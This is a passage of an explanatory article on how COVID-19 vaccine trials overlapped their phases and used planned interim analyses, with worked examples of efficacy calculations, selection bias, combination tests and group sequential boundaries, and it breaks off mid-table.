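# Overlapping Phases and Planned Interim Analyses in COVID-19 Vaccine Trials, and Their Use in AI Safety Experiments

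## What does a vaccine trial have to prove, and in what stages?

In a vaccine trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine to find out whether it is safe and whether it prevents a disease. Vaccine development normally takes 10 to 15 years, and more than 65% of candidates fail, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2020 the first COVID-19 vaccines went from the first volunteer's injection to emergency authorisation in the United States in about nine months. This was partly because developers merged phases that usually run one after another and tested for efficacy each time a preset number of participants had fallen ill. Either shortcut can give false answers if it is done badly. Researchers who run safety experiments on AI systems often need answers quickly too. They could copy these designs, but they would have to know which parts kept the error rate down and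 which depended on features specific to vaccines.

### The three phases

Phase 1 mainly tests safety. Researchers give increasing doses to a small group of healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100 (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Moderna's phase 1 trial, which began in Seattle on 16 March 2020, was planned for 45 people, 15 at each of three doses. NIH (2020), the US health research agency behind the trial, said that four people would get the lowest dose and the next four the middle dose. Investigators would then review the safety data before giving either dose to anyone else, and review it again before starting on the highest dose.

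Phase 2 usually enrolls a few dozen to several hundred people. Researchers use it to choose the dose and schedule, find common side effects and measure the immune response. BioNTech and its partner Pfizer, for example, used results from their early studies to pick one vaccine candidate, given as two doses of 30 micrograms, for their large trial (BioNTech, 2020).

Researchers find out only in phase 3 whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. A strong antibody response in phase 2 is encouraging, but in mid-2020 nobody knew what level of antibodies protected a person against COVID-19. In its June guidance, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore told developers to seek direct evidence of protection, which it expected to require many thousands of participants.

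The phases run in sequence because each one supplies something the next one needs (a tolerable dose, then a promising one) and because most candidates fail. It is better to discover a harmful vaccine in 45 people than in 30,000. Safety was a particular worry in 2020 because some vaccines against related coronaviruses had led to lung damage in animals later exposed to the live virus. The FDA wanted early trials to enrol only healthy adults at low risk of severe COVID-19, and safety and immune data from a few hundred people per candidate, dose and age group before a phase 3 trial began. It also accepted "seamless" trials, which merge phases under one protocol, if the protocol set out in advance the criteria for moving to the next phase.

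### A fair comparison

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is one minus the ratio of the disease rate among the vaccinated to the rate in the placebo group:

VE = 1 − (rate among the vaccinated ÷ rate in the placebo group)

Suppose each group has 10,000 people, followed for the same time, and 40 people in the vaccinated group fall ill compared with 100 in the placebo group. The ratio is 0.40, so VE is 60%. For the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 on placebo, which gives a VE of 95%. VE is a relative measure, so this means that the risk was 95% lower in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group, not that 5% of vaccinated people caught the disease. Fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people did, compared with fewer than one in 100 on placebo.

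The ratio measures the vaccine's effect only if the two groups (the "arms" of the trial) differ in nothing but the vaccine. To balance differences that exist before the trial, a computer assigns each volunteer to an arm by chance (randomisation), so that nurses, people who rarely go out and people with asthma end up in both arms in similar proportions. A placebo (an injection with no vaccine in it) and blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which injection) guard against differences that arise later. For example, a participant who knew she had the vaccine might go to more parties, and a doctor who knew might be slower to order a test. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, most of the staff of the sponsor (the company running the trial) were blinded in the large phase but not in phase 1, where they wanted to review data as it came in.

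Researchers write a statistical analysis plan to keep themselves from choosing a convenient definition of success once they see the numbers, which blinding does not prevent. The plan fixes the endpoints (the outcomes that count), the tests and the boundaries before anyone knows the results by arm. Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) specified three rules that could each change the estimate: a participant's first confirmed illness would count, counting would start seven days after the second dose, and the first test would cover only people with no sign of earlier infection.

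While the trial is running, an independent data monitoring committee sees the results by trial arm, but the sponsor stays blinded. The committee watches for harm. At each interim analysis (a planned comparison of the arms before the final number of cases is reached), it also checks the result against the boundaries in the plan and advises whether to continue. In a trial of a vaccine against the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, described in *CLOVER (CLOstridium difficile Vaccine Efficacy tRial) Study*, the committee did this after the first 30 cases. Five of the US-backed COVID-19 trials shared a single committee, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. The sponsor stays blinded because if it knew which arm was doing better, it could change recruitment or the plan itself to its advantage.

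### Why the number of cases matters most

When the two arms of a trial are the same size, the probability that a new case is in the vaccine arm depends on vaccine efficacy (VE). It is 50% if the vaccine does nothing. In general it is (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE), which is 41% for a VE of 30%, 29% for a VE of 60% and 5% for a VE of 95%. A trial estimates VE from the share of cases in the vaccine arm, so it needs enough cases to measure that share, and participants who stay well add almost no information.

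When the disease is rare, the usual formula for uncertainty depends on the number of cases, not the number of participants. With *a* cases in the vaccine arm and *b* in the placebo arm, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If a trial has 5 cases in the vaccine arm and 10 in the placebo arm, the estimated VE is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −46% to 83%, whether the trial enrolled 2,000 people or 200,000. With 50 cases against 100, the estimate is the same but the interval shrinks to roughly 30% to 64%.

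The number of cases a trial needs depends on which mistakes its planners want to avoid. They start with a null hypothesis, which says that the VE is no higher than some chosen value, and test whether the data contradict it. The type I error rate is the probability of declaring success when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of declaring success when the true effect has a stated size. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial used a null value of 30% VE and a type I error rate of 2.5%, and its statisticians wanted about 90% power if the true VE was 60%.

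Those choices nearly determine the size of the trial. At a VE of 60%, two of every seven cases fall in the vaccine arm, so with *D* cases in total the squared standard error is 3.5/*D* + 1.4/*D*, or 4.9/*D*. The trial has to tell a rate ratio of 0.40 from one of 0.70. For a 2.5% error rate and 90% power, the logarithms of those two ratios must lie 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors apart, which gives

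*D* = 3.24² × 4.9 ÷ [ln(0.40/0.70)]² ≈ 164

and 164 is the number in Pfizer's plan. A better vaccine needs fewer cases. The planners of a later trial, reported in *Efficacy of the tetravalent protein COVID-19 vaccine, SCTV01E*, assumed a VE of 70% and settled on 59 cases for the same power. (They appear to have used a rougher approximation; the formula above gives 82.)

A trial with *n* people in each arm, a yearly illness rate *r* in the placebo arm and a follow-up of *t* years can expect about *n* × *r* × *t* × (2 − VE) cases. Pfizer's statisticians assumed 17,600 usable participants per arm, an illness rate of 1.3% a year and six months of follow-up, which comes to 160 cases. They expected to lose a fifth of the volunteers, so they set total enrolment at 43,998. Doubling either the enrolment or the illness rate would halve the wait for the same number of cases, and the statisticians noted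 that a worse epidemic could bring the answer much sooner. This is why developers ran case-driven trials, which analyse the data after a set number of confirmed infections rather than on a set date.

By the same arithmetic, a trial needs many people and a long follow-up when cases of the disease appear slowly. *Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis* describes a trial with an expected yearly rate of 0.55%, which needed 3,506 people and two years of follow-up to collect 21 cases. That number was enough only because the trial was designed with a higher error rate and lower power, and to test just whether the vaccine's efficacy was above zero.

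### The 50% and 30% bars

In its June guidance, which was formally nonbinding, FDA called for a VE point estimate (the single best guess from the data) of at least 50% and a confidence interval with a lower limit above 30%. The same criterion applied to any interim analysis meant to detect efficacy early. Sponsors also had to control the type I error rate across all their looks at the data, which requires stricter boundaries than a single look would.

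Which of the two parts is harder to meet depends on the number of cases. Krause, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy*, gave 50 cases in the vaccine group against 100 in the placebo group as a result that would just satisfy both. With 60 cases in total, the lower limit is harder to meet, and the estimate has to be somewhat above 60% to pass. With 300 cases, an estimate of 45% would meet the 30% lower limit but fail because the estimate itself must be at least 50%.

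The 50% figure was a judgement. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) quotes Peter Marks, who headed FDA's vaccine centre: "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No". Marks argued that if the figure were much below 50%, the lower limit would admit vaccines that hardly worked. If it were 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until the population had become immune through infection.

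The lower limit was set above zero, although in most clinical trials the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect, as Janani, Phillips and colleagues (2024) note in *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design*. Krause, then an FDA official, and colleagues thought that a vaccine with a VE of 10% or 20% could make the pandemic worse, because people who believed themselves immune would drop other precautions. A weak vaccine could also replace the placebo in later trials. Researchers would then need a larger trial to show that a better vaccine worked better, and an even weaker one might pass as "not inferior" to the first. And with so many candidates in testing, a few were bound to look more effective than they were.

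The claim about behaviour was a conjecture, but the statistical worry is easy to check. By the approximation used above, a vaccine with a true VE of 20% would pass a 164-case trial more than a quarter of the time if the null value were zero, but well under 1% of the time if it were 30%. The higher null value makes the trial longer, because 90% power at a VE of 60% then takes 164 cases instead of 61. Null values above zero were also used outside COVID-19. The *C. difficile* trial had a null value of 20%, and *Designing HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trials* uses 25%, chosen with a minimally useful vaccine in mind.

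### Two months of follow-up

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020) added a minimum follow-up time, which a trial could not shorten even if cases came in quickly. An emergency use authorisation lets people receive an unapproved product during a declared emergency. To support one, the agency wanted phase 3 data with a median follow-up of at least two months after the full course of vaccination. It also wanted at least a month of safety follow-up on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and enough severe cases to see whether the vaccine was making the disease worse (five or more in the placebo group would generally be enough).

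Krause and Gruber (2020), who worked at FDA, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* why the agency wanted a median of two months of follow-up. Harmful reactions that doctors can plausibly link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. Protection from the first burst of antibodies might also begin to fade in the second month. A median of two months means that at least half the vaccinated participants have been followed that long, and the rest may have been followed for less. For a full licence, the agency generally wants at least six months of safety data.

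A trial will reach 164 cases sooner if it enrolls more volunteers or if infections are more common, but neither will shorten the two-month requirement.

### From March to December 2020

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine in phase 1 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme |
| 30 June | FDA publishes the 50% and 30% standard |
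| 27 July | Pfizer and BioNTech start their phase 2/3 trial |
| 6 October | FDA asks for a median of two months' follow-up |
| December | FDA authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines for emergency use |
| 14 December | First vaccinations of the US public |

The Pfizer-BioNTech efficacy trial started nineteen weeks after Moderna's first injection, and the first public vaccinations came another twenty weeks later. Trial design shortened both periods. In the first, developers merged phases or ran them side by side, and some did animal studies during the human trials instead of before them. In the second, they enrolled tens of thousands of people while the epidemic was growing and analysed the results as cases accrued, without waiting for recruitment to finish. Pfizer and BioNTech were still randomising participants on 14 November, according to the dates in *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine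 candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. Companies also saved time by starting large-scale manufacturing before they had results, in some cases with the US government carrying the financial risk, so they had doses to ship once the vaccines were authorised.

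## How were the trial phases overlapped, and when does overlap distort the result?

Developers overlapped phases in three ways, often using more than one in the same trial. They started a phase before they had full results from the previous one. They put two or three phases under one protocol, so they did not have to write, approve and staff a new trial each time. Some also pooled data from an earlier phase with later data in the final test of efficacy. Starting early or sharing a protocol does not change the data in the final test, so neither raises the type I error rate. Pooling can raise it if the researchers used the earlier data to choose what to test.

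Janani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of seamless (single-protocol) trial. In an operationally seamless trial, researchers remove the pause between phases but still analyse each phase separately. In an inferentially seamless trial, they also use the phase 2 data in the final test, so phase 3 needs fewer participants. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial was operationally seamless from phase 1 to phase 2 and inferentially seamless from phase 2 to phase 3.

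### One protocol for three phases

Pfizer ran the trial for BioNTech, which had developed several candidate vaccines. Each used RNA to make a person's cells produce a piece of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. The protocol, Pfizer's *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, allowed for two such pieces. BNT162b2 produced the full spike protein from the virus's surface, and BNT162b1 produced only the part that attaches to human cells.

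Between early May and late June 2020, investigators enrolled 195 healthy adults in phase 1, in 13 groups of 15. In each group, 12 people got a vaccine and three got a placebo. The groups differed in vaccine candidate, dose (10, 20 or 30 micrograms, plus 100 for BNT162b1) and age (18 to 55 or 65 to 85). Investigators started with younger adults and moved to a higher dose or to older people only after an internal Pfizer committee had reviewed the safety data. Volunteers reacted so strongly to 100 micrograms of BNT162b1 that investigators did not give them a second dose of that size. Pfizer could make these decisions quickly because, as the sponsor, it could see who had received vaccine or placebo in phase 1.

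On 27 July the companies announced that they had chosen BNT162b2, in two doses of 30 micrograms. The two candidates had produced similar levels of neutralising antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, so the companies based their choice largely on side effects. After the second 30-microgram dose, nine of the 12 younger adults on BNT162b1 had a fever, compared with two of the 12 on BNT162b2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 comparisons, although fever was only one of many reactions the companies looked at. Older adults, who most needed a vaccine, also tolerated BNT162b2 better. The companies also reported that T cells, the immune cells that help clear an infection, recognised more parts of the virus after BNT162b2.

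Phase 2/3 began the same day with only the chosen vaccine and a placebo. Phase 2 was the first 360 people randomised, half of them to the vaccine. Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* set a separate safety objective for this group, covering reactions and other adverse events up to seven days after the second dose. The trial as a whole tracked adverse events for a month after that dose and serious ones for six months. While enrolment continued, statisticians who knew the treatment assignments analysed the 360 participants' antibody levels a month after the second dose, and the data monitoring committee reviewed the results.

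The trial had nearly filled its original places by the time the committee could review a full set of phase 2 antibody results. Participants had their second injection 19 to 23 days after the first and were due to give the month-after blood sample 28 to 35 days later, so the last of the 360 could not supply it until at least 47 days after joining. On 12 September, 47 days after phase 2/3 opened, Pfizer and BioNTech said they expected to reach their initial target of 30,000 participants within a week. The safety data came sooner, from about the fourth week.

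The planned efficacy analysis covered only phase 2/3. It excluded the 195 volunteers from phase 1 but included the 360 from phase 2, as long as they met the same conditions as everyone else. This pooling needed no correction for selection, because Pfizer did not use their results to choose between vaccines or doses. The review could lead the companies only to continue or to stop, and an extra opportunity to stop cannot raise the chance of declaring success.

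### Oxford and Moderna

Oxford had only one candidate vaccine, so it did not have to choose between several. Its phase 1/2 trial opened on 23 April 2020 and enrolled 1,077 adults aged 18 to 55, some of whom got a meningitis vaccine as the control. A separate phase 2/3 trial opened in late May, about eight weeks before the group published its phase 1/2 results, and added older adults in stages. The group also ran trials in Brazil and South Africa.

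Oxford originally planned to give most participants one dose. It added a second after ten volunteers in the phase 1/2 trial showed stronger antibody responses to a second injection. The group intended to pool efficacy data from all four trials, including the early ones, but the first efficacy analysis included only trials with at least five cases. The UK phase 2/3 trial and the Brazilian phase 3 trial met that threshold, while the UK phase 1/2 trial and the South African trial did not. If the earlier trials had qualified, their data would have added little bias from the choice of schedule, because the ten volunteers behind that choice were not in the randomised comparison.

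Moderna used a separate protocol for each of its three phases, but the phases overlapped. Phase 1 began in March. Phase 2 began on 29 May, with 600 people assigned to 50 micrograms, 100 micrograms or a placebo. Phase 3 began on 27 July with 30,000 people and a dose of 100 micrograms. Moderna therefore chose the phase 3 dose before it had the phase 2 results comparing doses. Some phase 2 volunteers had joined in early July and had not yet had their second injection, which was due four weeks after the first. Moderna based its choice on phase 1, in which 100 micrograms produced a strong immune response with fewer severe reactions than 250 micrograms. Three of the 14 people who received a second injection of 250 micrograms had a severe reaction afterward.

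| Developer | Protocols | Choice based on early data | Early participants in the first efficacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | One for phases 1, 2 and 3 | Candidate and dose | Phase 2 included, phase 1 left out |
| Oxford | Separate phase 1/2, 2/3 and 3 trials | Two doses instead of one | Phase 1/2 trials had too few cases |
| Moderna | One for each phase | Dose | None |

All three developers used early results to decide what to test, but none picked the best-looking arm and then reused the data behind that choice in the main efficacy test.

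### Picking a winner and reusing its data

Suppose a company tests four vaccines, each against its own placebo group, and all four have a VE of exactly 30%. This is the null value, so any declaration of success is a false positive. The company waits for 40 cases in each comparison, then keeps the vaccine that looks best and collects another 40 cases for it.

With 40 cases at a VE of 30%, about 16 or 17 fall in the vaccine arm and 23 or 24 in the placebo arm. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is then about 0.32. The best of four independent estimates lies, on average, 1.03 standard errors on the favourable side of the truth. The winning vaccine's rate ratio will therefore look like roughly

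0.70 × exp(−1.03 × 0.32) ≈ 0.50

so its VE will seem to be about 50%, although it is no better than the other three.

The second batch of 40 cases has no such tilt and will on average point back to 30%. If the company uses only those cases, its test has the intended 2.5% error rate. If it pools all 80, the early luck stays in the average: the estimated VE is typically about 41%, and the probability of a false success is about 7.8%, three times what the company intended. (This uses the normal approximation. With two vaccines instead of four, the figure is about 4.5%, and a shared placebo group makes the inflation somewhat smaller.)

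The company would still tend to overestimate efficacy if it chose a treatment by antibody levels instead of cases. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the international body that harmonises drug rules, warns that picking the treatment with the largest estimated effect leads to overestimation on average, even if the choice is based on another endpoint that is only expected to predict efficacy. A group that happens to include people with strong immune systems may show both high antibody levels and few infections, so choosing it for its antibody levels also means choosing an infection count that is low by chance.

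### Combination tests and closed testing

Researchers who want to keep the early data can correct for their choice of arms by using two methods together. A combination test allows them to change the trial between stages, and closed testing accounts for the number of arms they chose from.

For a combination test, researchers calculate a separate p-value for each stage: *p*₁ from the data before the choice and *p*₂ from the data afterwards. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis is true. In the inverse-normal version, they convert each p-value to a standard normal score and take a weighted sum:

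*Z* = *w*₁ Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₁) + *w*₂ Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₂), with *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a p-value of 0.025 becomes a score of 1.96. The researchers declare success if *Z* exceeds 1.96. They must fix the weights in advance, usually in proportion to the square roots of the planned stage sizes.

If the null hypothesis is true and the stages use independent data, each score follows a standard normal distribution. So does their weighted sum, because the squares of the weights add up to one. This holds even if the researchers use the first stage's results to change the second stage's size, as long as they don't recalculate the weights after seeing the results.

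That corrects for changes to the second stage, but *p*₁ would still be too low if it came from the best of four vaccines. Closed testing corrects for this selection. If the vaccines are A, B, C and D, the researchers can claim that A works only after rejecting "A does not work" and every joint hypothesis that includes it, such as "neither A nor B works", up to "none of the four works". They test each of these eight hypotheses at 2.5%.

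Suppose A and C do not work and the other two do. To make a false claim about either A or C, the researchers would have to reject the hypothesis "neither A nor C works". That hypothesis is true, so they will reject it at most 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning holds whichever of the four do not work, and the researchers do not need to know which ones those are.

Suppose A has the smallest first-stage p-value, 0.02, and a second-stage p-value of 0.10. With equal weights and no correction, *Z* is (2.05 + 1.28) ÷ √2 = 2.36, so A passes. To test the hypothesis that none of the four works, a simple correction multiplies the first-stage p-value by four, to 0.08. This lowers the first-stage score from 2.05 to 1.41 and *Z* to 1.90, so A fails.

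If the second-stage p-value had been 0.05, the corrected *Z* would have been 2.16, enough for success. (A would also pass the tests of the other seven hypotheses, which involve fewer vaccines and so need a smaller correction.) The second stage alone would have failed, since 0.05 is above 0.025. The early data can therefore still help the chosen vaccine after the correction.

Neither method corrects the estimate of vaccine efficacy (VE). A trial can control its type I error rate and still overestimate VE, so regulators want FDA's E20 draft to encourage companies to use adjusted estimates that reduce this bias.

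In a case-driven trial, a volunteer who joins in the first stage and stays healthy may fall ill in the second, and so contribute data to both. If researchers choose an arm partly on such volunteers' antibody levels, the stages are no longer independent, and even a combination test can give too many false positives. Pfizer would have faced this problem if it had taken both candidates into phase 2/3 and dropped one after looking at the antibodies of the first 360 volunteers. One solution in the E20 draft is to choose the arm by a fixed rule that uses only the primary endpoint. Another is to define each stage by who enrolled in it and set its follow-up time or number of cases in advance.

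### Why leaving out phase 1 was enough

Pfizer needed none of this machinery, because its choice of candidate and its test of efficacy used different people. Suppose that none of the phase 1 options was better than the null value. Whichever one Pfizer chose, the later trial would have had a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring it a success. The overall probability is the average over the possible choices:

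P(false success) = Σ P(choose option *i*) × P(success in phase 2/3 | option *i*) = Σ P(choose option *i*) × 2.5% = 2.5%

The calculation is the same however Pfizer made the choice. The company could have based it on fevers, antibodies, manufacturing cost or a hunch, and could have looked at the phase 1 data as often as it liked. A bad choice would have lowered the chance of ending up with a good vaccine, but it could not have made a useless vaccine more likely to pass.

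Pfizer also lost very little information by leaving phase 1 participants out of the efficacy analysis. Only 24 people in phase 1 received BNT162b2 at 30 micrograms, and 39 received a placebo. At the illness rate that Pfizer's statisticians assumed, those 63 people would have added less than half a case in six months, towards a target of 164. Excluding early data sacrifices more information when early trials are large or the outcome is common, so researchers then have more reason to pool the data and apply a statistical correction.

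### What overlap put at risk

Overlapping the phases did not change the false-positive rate, but it exposed more people to a product that investigators knew less about. When phase 2/3 opened, Pfizer had based its choice on 24 people in its US trial who had received the final regimen, along with BioNTech's early study in Germany. If none of 24 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. With 180 vaccinated people in phase 2, that limit falls to about 1.7%. In a conventional programme, investigators would have had the larger group's results before vaccinating thousands.

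Pfizer's protocol included some protection against this. It set stopping rules for phase 1 and a separate rule for phase 2/3 in case the vaccine made COVID-19 worse. Under that rule, Pfizer would halt enrolment if severe cases in the vaccine group reached a preset number. Under another rule, it would take action short of a halt. Such rules limit the damage once harm appears, but they can't undo injections already given, and they are of little use for a harm that starts after most participants have had both doses.

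A company could also commit to the wrong dose. Moderna's phase 2 trial later showed that 50 micrograms, half the dose in the efficacy trial, also produced a strong antibody response. The smaller dose might have allowed the same supply to vaccinate more people, but by then the company had efficacy data only for 100 micrograms.

Sanofi and GSK waited for early results before starting phase 3. In December 2020 they reported that their vaccine had produced a weak immune response in older adults in a phase 1/2 trial of about 440 people, because the doses contained too little of the active ingredient. Reformulating the vaccine delayed phase 3 by months, but they found the fault before tens of thousands of volunteers had taken the weak version.

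Overlapping the phases also put money at risk. CureVac, a German company, enrolled about 40,000 people in a phase 2b/3 trial of an RNA vaccine at 12 micrograms, and in June 2021 reported a VE of 48%. It withdrew the vaccine from European review that October. Some scientists thought the dose had been too low, while the company blamed new variants of the virus, so it is unclear whether a longer phase 2 would have saved the money. In a pandemic, the chance of an earlier vaccine may justify risking money on a trial that fails. The extra risk to volunteers is harder to justify this way, because they bear it themselves.

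### What regulators now accept

The E20 draft, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) endorsed for consultation on 25 June 2025, covers adaptive designs, in which researchers may make a preplanned change to the trial after an interim analysis. It allows a confirmatory trial to start with two doses, drop one partway through and use the data from both stages in the final test. This is an inferentially seamless design, although the draft does not call it that.

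The conditions are fairly strict. Companies should specify in advance which treatments they may select, when they will look and what rule they expect to follow. They need a statistical method that controls the type I error rate, preferably one that still does so if they depart from the rule. For instance, the independent monitoring committee should be free to choose the lower dose if the higher one works slightly better but causes unexpected harm. A test with preset weights, like the one above, permits this. Only that committee and a separate statistical group should normally see interim results by arm.

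ICH says companies should limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and should generally not treat an adaptive design as a substitute for a proper dose-ranging trial. Pfizer's phase 1, with 12 vaccinated people in each group, looks small by that standard. ICH allows more flexibility in exploratory trials, because a later trial will usually test the findings. The sponsor may take part in interim decisions, and the protocol may describe general principles instead of an exact rule.

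Drug companies welcomed the draft ICH E20 guideline overall but objected that they would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Others wanted more worked examples and explicit recognition of designs that test several drugs or diseases together (EMA, *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*).

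E20 was still a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA's copy was labelled "Not for implementation". At its June meeting, the ICH assembly finalised an annex on good clinical practice instead, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November.

FDA has tried to shorten the waits between phases. In April 2026 it sought comments on a pilot for "real-time" trials, in which sponsors send the agency safety signals and other results as they arrive. Mondaq's *FDA Makes Moves to Modernize Drug Development Clinical Trial Paradigm* describes the aim as continuous trials with fewer "hiatuses" between phases. Two cancer trials served as tests, AstraZeneca's in phase 2 and Amgen's in phase 1b. FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program*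 reports that the agency had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial.

On 22 June 2026, FDA announced a larger set of measures as part of a government programme called Operation TrialBlazer (FDA, 2026). Most of them concern the period before phase 1. FDA clarified the minimum manufacturing data a company needs for a first human trial, which it thinks could save 6 to 12 months. It also proposed a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications. It formally launched the pilot on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Like Moderna's overlapping trials, these measures save calendar time without changing the final efficacy test.

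FDA issued two revised draft guidances for late-stage trials, neither specifically about seamless designs. One covers master protocols, which coordinate several studies under a common framework. The other explains when a company can win approval with one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two such trials. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights a provision directly relevant to overlap. If the single trial is highly persuasive, the early-phase data that justified starting it may be enough to count as the confirmatory evidence.

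Because the early data stay out of the main test, this is not pooling, and the test's error rate does not change. But a company usually runs a large trial because the early results looked good, and it tends to take forward the dose or patient group that looked best. The early results are therefore likely to overstate the product's effect, for the same reason that the winner's results did in the four-vaccine example. A reviewer who counts them as independent support will overestimate how much evidence there is, unless the early trial was large or the company had few options to choose from.

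## Why do repeated looks at the data cause false positives, and how are they corrected?

If researchers test a treatment that has no effect once at the 5% level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test the accumulating data five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. It rises to 25% with 20 looks and 37% with 100, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017). These tests are two-sided, so about half of the false positives would be claims of benefit and the rest claims of harm.

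The simplest case has one look halfway through the trial and one at the end. If the treatment has no effect, each test alone has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive is 8.3%. Both tests therefore give false positives in only 1.7% of these trials, so about a third of those that look significant halfway would still look significant at the end. In the other two-thirds, the result would no longer be significant with the full data, but a researcher who stops halfway doesn't collect the rest.

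Results from different looks are correlated because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. Researchers usually express a result as a z-score, which is the difference between the estimated effect and its null value, divided by the standard error. The correlation between the z-scores at two looks is the square root of the earlier look's amount of data divided by the later look's. With five equally spaced looks, the correlation is √(4/5), or 0.89, between the fourth and fifth, and 0.45 between the first and fifth. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of 14%.

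The overlap slows the rise in the error rate but doesn't stop it. The correlation between two looks depends only on the ratio of their case counts, so going from 50 cases to 100 creates as much new opportunity for a false positive as going from 500 to 1,000. Someone who keeps testing at the 5% level forever is therefore certain to get a false positive. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, simulated one-sided tests at the 5% level on trials with a fixed maximum size. They found error rates of 13% for five looks, 17% for ten, 21% for 20 and 40% for 500. From five looks onward, each doubling of the number of looks adds about four percentage points.

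Repeated looks can cause false positives even when nobody plans them. Four trials had compared cooling comatose survivors of cardiac arrest to 33 or 34 °C with little or no cooling. Their pooled results suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.05. For ten years, guidelines recommended cooling and nobody ran another randomised trial of that comparison. Wetterslev and colleagues treated the pooled trials as an interim analysis and got a much wider confidence interval, from a 37% reduction in deaths to a 12% increase. When a large new trial was added, the pooled result was no longer significant. They call the original finding a false positive, although the new trial compared 33 °C with 36 °C, so it did not test cooling against no temperature control.

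### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War. In his sequential probability ratio test, researchers choose two hypotheses and, after each observation, calculate how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. They stop when this likelihood ratio reaches an upper or a lower threshold. For a type I error rate α and a power of 1 − β, the thresholds are approximately

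upper = (1 − β) ÷ α, lower = β ÷ (1 − α)

With the Pfizer-BioNTech trial's hypotheses (a VE of 60% against a null value of 30%), a 2.5% false positive rate and 90% power, the upper threshold for the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.025 = 36 and the lower is 0.10/0.975 = 0.103. The ratio starts at 1. Each case in the placebo arm multiplies it by 1.21, and each case in the vaccine arm multiplies it by 0.69. Nineteen placebo cases with no vaccine cases would be enough to declare success, and each vaccine case raises the number of placebo cases needed by about two.

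The test controls the error rate because any sequence of cases that reaches the upper threshold is at least 36 times as probable under a VE of 60% as under a VE of 30%. Together, those sequences have a probability of about 90% if the VE is 60%. If the VE is 30%, their probability is at most a thirty-sixth of that, or 2.5%. This argument holds even if researchers check the data after every case, and anytime-valid tests build on it.

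Wald's test is fast on average. By his approximations, this one would need about 88 cases if the VE were 60% and about 59 if it were 30%, compared with 164 for a single test. But it has no maximum number of cases. If the VE were 47%, roughly midway between the hypotheses, the average would be about 115 cases, but more than a fifth of trials would go past 164. Wetterslev and colleagues suggest that the lack of a maximum is why medical researchers rarely used the test. They say that such a trial might never end, although in theory it always does. A sponsor would still have to book clinics and make doses without knowing when the trial would end, and have someone analyse the unblinded data after every case.

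### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Most trials instead use a group sequential design, with a few planned analyses and a fixed maximum size. Planners set the success boundaries together so that the probability of crossing at least one of them under the null hypothesis equals the intended error rate.

Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look. For five looks and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the z-score must reach 2.41 each time (a one-sided p-value of 0.008), compared with 1.96 for a single test. Dividing 2.5% by five would give 0.005, which is stricter than necessary because the results at different looks are correlated.

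Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming made the early boundaries much stricter than usual and the last one only slightly stricter. With five looks, the boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) calculates both sets of boundaries and a third set that uses up the error rate in equal steps. The percentages show the cumulative probability of a false success by each look.

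| Look | Share of data | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 (0.00%) | 2.41 (0.79%) | 2.58 (0.50%) |
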